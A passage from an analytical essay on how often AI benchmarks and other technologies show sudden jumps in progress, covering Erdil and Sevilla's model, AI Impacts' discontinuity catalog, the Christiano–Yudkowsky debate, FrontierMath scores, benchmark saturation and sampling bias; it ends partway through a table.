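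They describe such improvements as an order of magnitude larger than recent ones, a generous rounding of 7.4. An improvement ten times the expected size should come once in 94 if the standard deviation is exactly 1, and once in 61 with the fitted value of about 1.08. "One in fifty" is therefore about right, but the data can't distinguish it from one in thirty or one in a hundred. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, calls the evidence tentative.

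Under this model, even AlexNet, the most famous jump in the recent history of AI, is not especially rare. The error rate fell from 25.8% to 16.4%, a gain of 0.57 in log odds. That is four times the expected gain for the second improvement on a benchmark, but it should still happen about one time in ten, far more often than one in fifty.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by predicting the final improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks. They used two measures of error, one of which gives extra weight to large misses.

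| Prediction | Average error | Average error, large misses weighted |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Model with power-law shrinkage | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Model with exponential shrinkage | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The model clearly does better than a forecast of no improvement, but this is a weak test because every benchmark in it had one more improvement, so that forecast was certain to be wrong. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla also compared their model with a moving average of past improvements, and its advantage was small enough to be luck. The AI records were too short to make this comparison well, or to establish whether improvements shrink by a power law or exponentially.

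The model also cannot represent a lasting change in the rate of progress. In a few of the speedrunning records, slow progress gave way to much faster progress, but there were too few of these for Erdil and Sevilla to model. If an AI benchmark changed in this way, the regression would treat each larger improvement as a separate chance event.

The two studies also seem to disagree about saturation. Erdil and Sevilla infer from the slow shrinkage that most benchmarks were far from their limits in 2021, while Ott and colleagues found that over a third of curves flattened early. This is probably because a benchmark that stops producing records shows up as a flat curve on the map but adds no more improvements to the regression. Erdil and Sevilla's result therefore describes benchmarks on which people were still making progress.

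### From curves to improvements

A 22% share of curves and a 2% share of improvements are much closer than they look, because a curve contains several improvements and each one is a chance for a large step. If one improvement in fifty is ten times the expected size and these events are independent, the chance that a curve has at least one is:

$$1 - 0.98^{n}$$

where *n* is the number of improvements. That comes to 8% for a curve with four improvements, the fewest that Ott and colleagues allowed. It is 17% for nine improvements and 23% for thirteen.

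The 1,079 curves each contain at least four improvements, or at least 4,316 in all. If each of the 241 bursts consisted of one big step, those steps would be at most 5.6% of all improvements.

The rest of the difference comes from what counts as large. In a record with four improvements, the last needs to be only three times the size of each of the others to make up half of the total gain, which is enough to give the curve a late burst. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, improvements of three times the expected size happen about 15% of the time. A burst can also consist of several quick steps, none of them exceptional. So both figures could easily be true of the same data.

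### From improvements to years

We can roughly convert both figures into years. Erdil and Sevilla observe that the time between records is roughly constant, or grows only slowly. If a benchmark's record is broken every six months and each improvement is of the expected size, an improvement ten times that size equals five years of progress. Subtracting the six months that passed leaves a discontinuity of four and a half years.

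That uses the recent rate of progress. AI Impacts normally averages over the whole earlier trend, which includes the larger early improvements, so its method gives a smaller jump. The last column shows this for the tenth improvement on a benchmark that has otherwise followed the model exactly.

| Time between records | Jump at the recent rate | Jump at the average rate since the start |
|---|---|---|
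| 3 months | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 years | 18 years | 9.1 years |

On most active benchmarks, a one-in-fifty improvement would fall well short of a moderate discontinuity. Even at the recent rate, it would equal ten years of progress only if records were more than thirteen months apart. At that pace, a benchmark with nine earlier improvements would have about ten years of history, and Ott and colleagues' data go back only to 2008. A large discontinuity would require about eleven years between records.

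We therefore shouldn't compare "one in fifty" with the AI Impacts finding that large robust discontinuities make up 1.4% of new data points. The percentages are similar, but a jump of 100 years is a very different event from an improvement of ten times the expected size.

### Data for a count in years

A direct count would need the date and score of every record, including the unremarkable ones just before a jump. The test would have to stay the same, or its versions would have to overlap enough to connect them, and the history would have to be long enough to estimate the rate of improvement before the jump. The archived tables from Papers With Code could supply this for some of the 1,935 benchmarks with three or more dates, but many of those trends would be as short as AlexNet's, and the missing records would still have to come from the original papers.

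The replacements for Papers With Code are better at showing which systems lead now than at reconstructing the past. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revived site that, one week after its launch in May 2026, had about 3,000 results, mostly for models that a popular software library supports. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's own leaderboards accept only models that anyone can download from its site. This excludes most record-setting models from the leading companies. Hugging Face also offers scores from many benchmarks in one file, according to its *Hub documentation*, but users have to add release dates from elsewhere.

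The data closest to what this count needs covers a single field, graph learning, in which systems make predictions about networks such as molecules or citations between papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. Each dataset has about 250 results on average, and the leaderboard's site plots the record for each one over time. The extraction relies on public source files, which are available for about 80% of papers at the main conferences. Some of the leaderboard's tables may mix results from incompatible versions of a test.

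We should take earlier scores from a full collection rather than from the paper that announces a new method, because an ordinary improvement can look like a jump if that paper lists worse scores for older methods. In Ritzert's data, 67.1% of papers gave at least one older method a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. That percentage is probably somewhat too high, because each paper contains about 31 results and Ritzert didn't correct for making so many comparisons. But many of the gaps were large. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have moved the older method at least halfway to the record.

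Epoch AI's collection is the best source for general-purpose models. It launched with two benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 that feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, with index scores for 264 models. Epoch AI provides the data for free, along with an example script for tracking the best model on a benchmark over time, so the dates and scores are easy to get.

Epoch AI also handles flawed tests more carefully than a raw leaderboard does. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a perfect system could have scored only about 57%. Epoch AI rescales those scores with 57% as the maximum, and uses the corrected version of the test wherever it has results from both.

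The index's weakness is its short history. Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too few scores for them. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to 166. The record had risen by only 36 points since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of more than 140 points at once.

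The index is much better suited to finding a change of slope, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes it as the baseline for judging whether a company's progress has sped up. Data are scarce even for that purpose, and Epoch AI said its study of acceleration was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models.

Because these histories are so short, months are a more useful unit than decades. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview's lead is tiny by the standards of the AI Impacts catalog, but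 it is about half as long as the trend used to measure it. By that ratio, it was a bigger surprise than the 2008 jump in computer chess, which was about a sixth as long as its trend.

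## Benchmarks that nobody had seriously tried

A long record can be as uninformative as a short one if nobody was working on the test. Suppose the best score stays at 60% for ten years and then rises to 80%. The dates and scores alone don't show how surprising that jump is. If twenty teams had spent those years trying to beat 60%, the test was evidently hard and the new result is surprising. But if nobody had attempted it since the first few entries, the ten years without progress are almost no evidence that the test was hard, and 80% may have been within reach for years.

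### How counts treat idle years

Besides requiring two earlier points, AI Impacts skips a result if its researchers expect that earlier data are missing. Its subtraction of idle years can also remove a jump entirely. Suppose a record rises from 40 to 60 over ten years, stands still for another ten, and then reaches 80. The old rate was 2 points a year, so the size of the discontinuity is:

$$\frac{80-60}{2} - 10 = 0 \text{ years}$$

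Zero is a sensible answer if the field kept advancing while nobody ran this test. Better methods and faster computers would have accumulated in the meantime, so the first team to run it again would have recorded ten years of progress at once. But if people had been trying and failing, zero is a poor answer, because progress had stopped and 2 points a year was no longer a good guide to what would happen next.

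One small improvement during the flat period changes the result completely. Here, someone scores 61 in year 19, a year before the jump to 80:

| Results before the jump | Earlier yearly rate | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after year 10 | 2.0 | 0 years |
| 61 in year 19, rate measured from year 0 | 1.1 | 16 years |
| 61 in year 19, rate measured from year 10 | 0.11 | 170 years |

Repeated attempts at a benchmark are likely to produce small records like this one, so the formula partly distinguishes benchmarks that are hard to improve on from ones people have ignored, though only by accident.

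Centuries without a new record also lower the average rate of progress, which makes later jumps look bigger. The Washington Monument of 1884 was only about nine metres taller than a record from 1311, but it counts as a large discontinuity of 106 years. Record heights had grown by an average of 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC, so nine metres equalled almost 680 years of progress, but only 573 years had passed. By much the same average, the Eiffel Tower of 1889 was 9,449 years early. The researchers also tracked the tallest freestanding structure in existence at each date. They measured that trend from 1874, which made the same tower 54 years early.

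Columbus's second voyage is 1,465 years ahead of a trend with two earlier points, dated 999 and 1492. A researcher wrote "nobody trying" beside it and did not count it as robust. The voyage still accounts for three of the catalog's 39 large discontinuities, because it set records for carrying messages, passengers and soldiers. Of the 88 discontinuities, 31 came more than ten years after the previous record. A gap alone doesn't show that people had stopped trying, and some gaps appear only because the figures for book production cover whole centuries or half-centuries.

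The two large studies of AI benchmarks use a benchmark's first result only as a starting point, so neither counts the step from no result to a first result. But if the first result is a simple baseline from the people who built the test, the first serious attempt will still appear as an improvement. Erdil and Sevilla's model partly allows for this, because it predicts that early improvements will be the largest. Ott and colleagues' curves are equally flat whether people tried and failed to improve on a benchmark or nobody tried, so they can't show how many of the late bursts of improvement came after a period when nobody was trying.

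### Do neglected areas jump more?

Christiano argued in a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021 that sudden jumps are more likely on benchmarks that few people have worked on. When many people compete on a metric, someone uses each improvement soon after it becomes possible, and the record rises in small steps. When hardly anyone is working on it, several improvements can pile up until a newcomer uses them all at once. Christiano thinks big jumps are rare and become much rarer as a technology grows more important, because more people then work on it and care about the results.

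The atomic bomb is an awkward case for this argument, since explosives already received plenty of attention in the 1940s. Christiano treats the bomb as the outer limit of what is plausible. It took years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was just as good an example. Christiano answered that the first aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry in the meantime.

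They also disagreed about Go. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo contained only a little new technology compared with earlier AI systems, but still broke the trend in Go. An earlier system can have nearly all the necessary ideas and still perform much worse. Christiano replied that such rapid progress was possible because people had invested extremely little in Go programs, far less than in chess programs.

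Christiano's estimate of the jump roughly doubled during the conversation. The first AlphaGo did not seem like a big discontinuity to Christiano, but he put its successor about five years ahead of the nearest competition. Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, since someone could have searched with hindsight for a metric that made the jump look predictable. Christiano replied that the trend of one stone a year predated AlphaGo, and redid the calculation in Elo points. The successor was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, which put the successor 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years.

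Go had become less neglected by the time AlphaGo appeared, because both Google and Facebook were investing in it. The earlier trend in Go programs' performance had come mostly from much smaller projects. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolated that trend and suggested that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. His forecast was reasonable on the assumption that Go would stay a small field.

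This history doesn't settle the argument. Christiano attributes the jump to the surge of investment. But Yudkowsky expects a similar surge with advanced AI, when an exciting result persuades a company to spend $100 million on scaling up a system. A slightly weaker predecessor would never have attracted that money. If he is right, a field could be crowded while the particular approach that mattered was still cheap and little explored.

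Yudkowsky also doubted that having many people involved makes change smooth. Investors have a strong incentive to anticipate bad news, yet markets were swinging sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, weeks after he had read about them. The example is weak, since the market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, as Christiano noted. Yudkowsky agreed that a move of about 2% was close to noise, but he had meant the wider swings around it.

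A participant in the later online discussion raised a problem that seems more serious. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Someone defending the neglect argument can always define the field narrowly enough to make it look uncrowded before a jump. To test the argument, we would have to define the field and measure the effort before looking for jumps. Chess and Go fit the argument well, with largest jumps of about four years in chess and perhaps ten in Go, but they are weak evidence because they are only two games and were chosen after the fact.

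### How incentives smooth popular benchmarks

Progress on crowded benchmarks may also look smoother than progress in the underlying methods. Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that researchers often tune a new method only until it beats the record, because that is enough for a good paper. Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a neural network during training. Removing it would badly harm later systems, even after retuning, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record ImageNet error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

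Suppose a new method could cut an error rate from 5% to 3.5%. Its inventors publish when they reach 4.8%. Other teams adopt the method, tune it a little more and publish at 4.5%, 4.2%, 3.9% and 3.5%. The benchmark's history then contains five modest improvements, although nearly all of the progress came from one idea.

This is a different claim from Christiano's. A smooth benchmark trend is good evidence about what to expect from AI if competition makes progress itself smooth, but it is much weaker evidence if researchers are only spreading large advances over several papers, particularly for a future in which their incentives are different. Greenblatt concludes that the evidence is weaker, but acknowledges that some methods, such as residual networks, seem to have beaten the record by a wide margin.

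One objection from commenters on the essay was that ImageNet was nearly saturated, so even a major advance could gain only a fraction of a point, and labelling mistakes limited the gains further. This undermines the batch normalisation example, because we can't tell how much the gain was limited by researchers stopping early and how much by the little room left for improvement.

Another commenter agreed that incentives add points to the curve but saw no reason that would prevent a jump. A third expected people to have similar incentives just before human-level AI, with many teams pursuing tiny improvements on whatever measure they cared about. Someone replied that researchers might still overlook a simple idea with a large effect, but admitted that heavily funded fields seem to explore their ideas efficiently. These objections don't refute the basic mechanism, but the essay gives only one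 worked example and doesn't estimate how often researchers stop early.

### Tests that begin near zero

People who build a hard benchmark usually choose questions that current systems get wrong, so the record starts near zero even though nobody has neglected the underlying skill. FrontierMath is an example. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so at least one leading company was interested from the beginning.

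Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score at the time was 2%, rising to 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a less accurate forecast. In March 2025, Todd expected the trend to continue, bringing the score to 32% by the end of 2026. Models passed that a year early and reached 94% by September 2026.

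One forecast was almost exactly right and the other was far too low, though both forecasters had the same few early scores. Neither had an established rate of progress to extend. Under AI Impacts' rules, we also can't measure the jump from 2% to 24%, because only one score came before it, which is too few to establish a rate.

By September 2026 there were enough scores to try calculating how early the 94% arrived. The next table shows the results, using one score from the end of 2024 and one from the end of 2025, about 0.7 years before the 94%. OpenAI's o3 announcement gave two scores, one around 25% and one of 10% or less, possibly because the higher one used much more computation, so the table includes a calculation for each.

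| Scores used | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | September 2026 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, higher o3 score | 24% | 40.7% | 94% | 2.5 years early |
| Original, lower o3 score | 10% | 40.7% | 94% | 1.0 years early |
| Rescaled, higher o3 score | 42% | 71% | 94% | 0.1 years early |
| Rescaled, lower o3 score | 18% | 71% | 94% | 0.3 years late |

The last two rows divide the early scores by 57%, the most a perfect system could have scored on the original, faulty version. The late score comes from the June 2026 version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

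The apparent jump disappears on the corrected scale. This result is approximate because it assumes that all the scores cover comparable problems, but the error rate in the original test matters more than the choice of trend line. FrontierMath also has little room left for further jumps, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the test.

Scores on a successor benchmark are starting near zero. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Each system has to prove or disprove the conjectures in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

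AI had begun solving open problems before August. In May, an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in the plane, and in July Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Any problem that AI had solved before August was ineligible for the new benchmark, so its low first scores are partly a result of how Bloom had to choose the problems. If the next model solved 20 of them, the benchmark alone would provide no earlier rate for comparison.

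Running older models on the new test won't help much if they all score zero. A combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is more useful, because it can show how quickly the models were improving before any could solve a problem on the new test.

### Measuring effort

To tell a neglected task from a difficult one, we need to know how hard people were trying. The AI Impacts catalog has a column for guessing that effort on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of papers, the number of entrants and the amount of money spent are less subjective measures.

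Counting papers is the easiest way to estimate how often people have tried a benchmark, but authors can cite a benchmark without attempting it, and they often don't publish failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes on open problems but not its failures. A count of announced solutions therefore doesn't show how many attempts there were.

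Contest results are better evidence of how many teams tried a benchmark, because they usually include the losers. Only four teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2011, the year before AlexNet, but researchers had been competing in other image-recognition contests for years. AlexNet's jump therefore came in either a neglected area or a crowded one, depending on whether we count the teams in that contest or in the whole field.

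The number of entrants also doesn't measure their size. AlphaGo was a single entrant, but Christiano thought its first version had taken much more engineering than any earlier Go program. Spending figures would show that difference, but companies rarely publish them for a single benchmark.

Even with good figures, we have to assume some relation between effort and progress. Suppose four teams raise a record by 2 points a year, and then 40 teams raise it by 20 points in the next year. At the old rate, 20 points would take ten years, so the result is nine years early in calendar time. If progress is proportional to the number of teams, there is no jump, because each team contributed half a point a year throughout. But 40 teams will duplicate some of each other's work. If progress grows with the square root of the number of teams, we would expect 6.3 points in the year, and at that rate the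 result is about two years early.

Guesses about effort can easily be wrong. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because many companies optimise for it, but the median forecast was 88% and the best score was only 80.9%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, some expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI gives other possible reasons for both errors, but both assumptions about companies' behaviour pushed the forecasts in the wrong direction.

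Controlling effort when designing a benchmark is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards. Adamczewski and Bloom allow each model $300 per problem and no human help. If later models run under the same rules, their scores can't rise just because someone paid for longer attempts, though a company could still spend more on training its model for this kind of problem.

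## Which records get cataloged, and how that biases the count

The choice of which records to catalog affects how frequent jumps appear to be, so the estimated frequency can be wrong even if every jump in the catalog is measured correctly.

### Searching where jumps seem likely

AI Impacts calls its rates a loose upper bound because it looked for technologies that people already suspected of jumping. According to a commenter in an online discussion, someone suggests a technology because it looks discontinuous, a researcher takes a quick look, and only the promising cases get a proper search for data. Of the trends that got that far, 32% had a large robust discontinuity. The share among all technologies is probably much lower.

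AI Impacts also points out a bias in the other direction, since it may have missed jumps in trends that it searched for only part of their history. This effect seems small, because 70% of the trends with at least one discontinuity had a second, compared with 78% of those it had searched enough to find more.

The fifty or so suggestions that nobody finished investigating could change the result much more. If each is a single trend and none contains a large robust discontinuity, the share falls from 12 in 38 to 12 in 88, or 14%. If they all contain one, it rises to 70%. The second case is far-fetched, but researchers often dropped suggestions for lack of data, so we can't tell whether including them would raise or lower the share.

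Requiring good data probably excludes some real jumps from the count. The price of books fell steeply after the printing press arrived in Europe, but AI Impacts doesn't count this as a large robust discontinuity because the earlier price trend is too unclear.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, started from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. It consists of 50 technologies with history articles on Wikipedia, from aviation and radar to condoms and roller coasters. For most of them, Sempere read the article and judged whether progress had been discontinuous:

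| Judgement | Technologies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Big discontinuity | 12 | 24% |
| Medium | 9 | 18% |
| Small | 11 | 22% |
| Probably none | 18 | 36% |

Sempere gives a range of 8% to 24% for big discontinuities. The upper figure is 12 of the 50 technologies. For the lower figure, Sempere assumed that about a third of those 12, or four, would pass AI Impacts' test for large robust discontinuities, and did not reread the histories more strictly. The one-third share comes from AI Impacts' own trends, about a third of which had passed the test.

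The two projects overlap enough for a rough check. The commenter who described the funnel found that AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as big and one as medium, and AI Impacts found large robust discontinuities in three. Three of eight is close to a third, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 9% to 76%. Applying that interval to the 12 big cases gives between one and nine technologies with such discontinuities, or 2% to 18% of the list.

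The judgements are much looser than a calculation in years. For petroleum, Sempere wrote only that people had used it since ancient times and that it took off around 1850. For chromatography, a way of separating mixtures, Sempere acknowledged being unfamiliar with the field. Sempere also suspected that an interest in discontinuities might lead to false positives.

Another commenter went through the 12 big cases and doubted several. Petroleum use would surge whenever oil replaced something worse, even if heating and travel improved gradually. The MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible, was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor. A third commenter added that the growth in computation per dollar barely changed when the MOSFET appeared. Aviation and PCR, a method for copying DNA, went from nothing to something, which AI Impacts treats as a separate kind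 of jump. Still, the second commenter thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history.

Another objection was that some categories were too broad. A field as wide as robotics contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this by dividing the list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones, and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group. That was only five broad categories and seven narrower ones, so it is weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter.

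An invention is more likely to get a history article, and so to be on the list, if it changed something, which raises the share of inventions with jumps. PCR, for example, is on the list largely because it was a breakthrough. The list also includes perpetual motion machines, which can't have had a jump because none of them work, but removing them would raise the share only from 24.0% to 24.5%.

### Why fast progress gets reported

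Grace warned in 2013 that the algorithms people write about may be the ones improving unusually fast, or occasionally unusually slowly, and gave the 2004 report in support of large physics simulations as an example. Grace recommended relying on assessments planned before anyone knew the results, and therefore ranked competitions above retrospective studies, since contest organisers choose problems without knowing which will become easy.

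In SAT solving competitions, solving times fell by about 19% a year. Marques-Silva published times for an earlier set of seven hand-picked problems, but only two have exact times for both 1994 and 2001. The time for one fell from 41 seconds to 0.02, or 66% a year, and the time for the other fell from 1,805 seconds to 0.01, or 82% a year. The years differ and the hardware is unclear, so selection may explain only part of the gap between these rates and the competition rate.

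Competitions also have biases, some of which hide progress. Grace's average leaves out problems that no solver finished, because they have no solving time. This excludes the step from unsolved to solved, where performance on Marques-Silva's problems improved most. The average is therefore a better guide to ordinary progress than to the frequency of large jumps.

Grace's averaging method also understates progress when solving times are noisy. Suppose a problem takes either 50 or 200 seconds at random, and solvers haven't improved. The later time divided by the earlier one is equally likely to be 1, 4, ¼ or 1, which averages 1.56. Solving appears to have become 56% slower, because a fast time followed by a slow one raises the average more than the reverse lowers it.

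Publishing the problems creates a bias in the opposite direction, since developers can tune their solvers to problems that are reused. Grace doubted that this mattered much, because progress was faster on the random problems, which are new each time.

Choosing what is easy to measure probably also makes progress look faster. People work to improve scores on the measure, so speech recognition may improve faster on a standard test than in the many settings where people want to use it. A sample biased towards fast progress is still useful for estimating the high end of how common large jumps are. If they are uncommon even in that sample, they are probably uncommon elsewhere.

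### Benchmarks that people abandon

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how some benchmarks attract many entries early on, while others fall out of use because the subject is crowded or the test is awkward to run. The popular ones eventually mature, and someone often replaces them with a harder version. A catalog built from popular benchmarks leaves out many short, flat records, so the share of records with a jump looks higher than it is.

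A striking result sometimes makes a benchmark popular. A test of whether models match verbs to their subjects became better known after researchers used it to show that older recurrent networks had an advantage over transformers. Anyone who finds benchmarks through famous papers will therefore collect too many on which some method did surprisingly well.

The choice of tasks in a benchmark can also raise or lower the count. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and averaged them over every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. A new model could therefore set a record on one version of the benchmark and not on another.

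In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text-based tests for language models that were 1 to 114 months old. They found high or very high saturation on 29, including 14 where it was very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% for benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

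Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the estimated uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{standard error of the gap}}$$

An index near 1 means that the top five models are indistinguishable, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions. If the top scores on a 10,000-question test are 92% and 90%, the index is 0.78, but it would be practically zero if all 10,000 questions were counted. When the researchers used the full sizes for their 60 benchmarks, the ranking changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

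The index can also be high when five models are all stuck at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model may end it, so a catalog that drops stagnant benchmarks can easily miss a jump.

Their sample has a survival bias as well. They drew many of the 60 benchmarks from reports that model developers published between 2022 and 2025, and required each of those benchmarks to appear in at least five reports. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every model passes, so the old benchmarks in the sample are probably the ones that lasted. The saturation rate among all old benchmarks is therefore likely to be higher than 54.5%.

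### A jump that falls between two tests

Saturation can hide a jump even when people test every system. In this invented example, ability rises by one unit a year except for a jump in year 6. The old test can't measure anything above 10, so researchers build a harder one and first use it in year 7.

| Year | Real ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
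| 6 | 18 | 10 | – |
| 7 | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 21 | 10 | 21 |
| **Largest discontinuity** | **12 years** | **4 years** | **none** |

The leap of 13 units in one year is a moderate discontinuity, but on the old test it is a gain of only 5 units, and the new test begins after it. Someone who cataloged both tests would count two records, neither with a ten-year jump. This is likely to happen often, because the leap is the reason the new test exists. Running the systems from years 4 and 5 on the new test would recover the full jump, if the test can measure abilities that low.

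The starting date affects yearly rates too. Sempere found that the average wait from the first mention of a technology to its first big discontinuity was 1,055 years, which suggests a rate of about 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing and starting no earlier than 1750 cut the average to 88 years and raised the rate to about 1%. Both averages include only technologies that eventually had a big discontinuity, so both rates are too high for technologies in general.

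AI Impacts' yearly rate has a similar problem. It is 0.1% if every trend counts equally, but around 0.02% when AI Impacts pools the years from all the trends, because a few trends go back thousands of years with very little data.

### Yearly contests and coarse dates

Infrequent measurement can combine several small steps into one big jump. Suppose a record has been rising by 1 point a year, and then three new methods each add 4 points, in April, August and December. Someone who tracks every result and keeps using the old rate will find three discontinuities of 3.7 years, each too small to count. A contest held each December will show one gain of 12 points, a discontinuity of 11 years.

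The three small discontinuities add up to the large one. If the earlier rate is held fixed, the size of a merged jump is always the sum of its parts, and a period without progress counts as negative. Infrequent measurement can therefore hide a jump as well. If a record that had been rising one point a year gains 12 points in one year and then nothing for four years, a yearly contest shows an 11-year discontinuity, but a contest held every five years shows one of only 7 years.

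The catalog's figures for book production are an extreme case of sparse data, with one point every fifty or hundred years. They account for five discontinuities, four of them large. Data this coarse can't show whether book production jumped within a few years or grew faster for decades.

AI Impacts uses the latest possible date for an advance, which can also shift a jump from one result to the next. If an advance from 2011 is dated 2015, its discontinuity shrinks by four years. The next advance then seems to follow four years sooner than it did, so its discontinuity grows by about four years.

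### A sampling plan

A better count would start from a list of all the benchmarks that existed on some past date, including those later abandoned. Researchers would draw a random sample from the list before looking at any scores. They would also decide in advance which metric to use, how to estimate the earlier trend, and how large a jump must be to count, since each of these choices can create or remove a discontinuity.

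If about 20% of benchmarks contain a jump, the researchers would need about 62 benchmarks with results at three or more dates to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. They would have to draw roughly twice as many to get them, because only 51% of the Papers With Code benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined had results at that many dates.

The researchers should track every record over the same years and measure gains over the same interval, such as six months. When a benchmark saturates, they should continue with a harder one and run several of the same systems on both, so that they don't miss a jump that happens around the switch. If a benchmark began partway through the period, they should test earlier systems on it where possible.

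The published results should include every benchmark in the sample, even those with no jump or too little data. Suppose the researchers draw 121 benchmarks, can measure 62, and find jumps in 12. Jumps then appear in 19% of the measurable benchmarks, but the share among all 121 could be anywhere from 10% to 59%, depending on how many of the other 59 had jumps. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range if half the records were still missing, so the effort would be better spent finding old results in the original papers.

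## Deciding what caused a jump

Even a perfect random sample of benchmarks would only show how often records jump, not why. When a new method and a new record arrive together, the method may not be the cause, because other things often change at the same time. The winners may have used more compute, as AlphaGo's developers did, or more data. More people may have been working on the problem, or the same people may have been working harder. A newcomer may have brought money and skills that the regular competitors lacked, and might have won with almost any sensible method.

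### Four tests for an imported technique

We can be more confident in crediting an imported technique if it passes four tests:

- It had already succeeded in another domain before the jump.
- Removing it removes the gain.
- The gain survives when the old and new systems use the same compute.
- Rivals who adopt it improve too.

The result of the first test depends on how broadly we describe the technique. Nearly every AI record of the past decade used an import if the technique is described as "neural networks", but none did if it is described as one exact program with all its settings. A good description is narrow enough that a researcher could take the technique out of the new system and put back whatever it replaced.

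That replacement is the second test, and it can be misleading when two causes depend on each other, as hardware and software did in SAT solving. Here are four invented scores on one benchmark:

| | Old compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 55 |
| New method | 55 | 80 |

The record rises from 50 to 80. Removing either the new method or the extra compute loses 25 of the 30 points, so each seems to explain 83% of the gain. Adding only one of them to the old system raises the score by just 5 points, or 17% of the gain. Averaging the two results gives each cause 15 points, which is a reasonable split if we need one, but it is more informative to report that 20 of the 30 points require both the method and the compute.

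For the third test, we need to choose a level of compute. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so comparing small models would understate its contribution to records set by large ones. As with AlphaGo, we should also count the compute used in training.

The fourth test is the best protection against crediting a method for a talented newcomer's skill, since rivals who adopt the method keep their own staff and hardware. It works less well if they adopt it as a finished product, such as a downloaded trained network, because they also benefit from the compute and data used in training.

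### AI Impacts' scores for ten large jumps

AI Impacts scored each jump in its catalog from 0 to 5 on how much it came from a "fundamentally new approach", and marked each score as either more certain or less certain. It also planned scores for a spike in effort and for general technical progress, but left those columns empty, so we can't use the catalog to compare new methods with extra effort as causes.

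The table lists the ten events that produced large robust discontinuities. The first two columns of judgements come from AI Impacts, and the last is based on the definition of an imported technique.

| Event | New approach (0–5) | Certainty | Imported technique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | 5 | more | Yes, from land |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 5 | more | No |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 4 | more | Yes, from shorter flights |
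| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | 4 | more | Yes, from shorter-range rockets |
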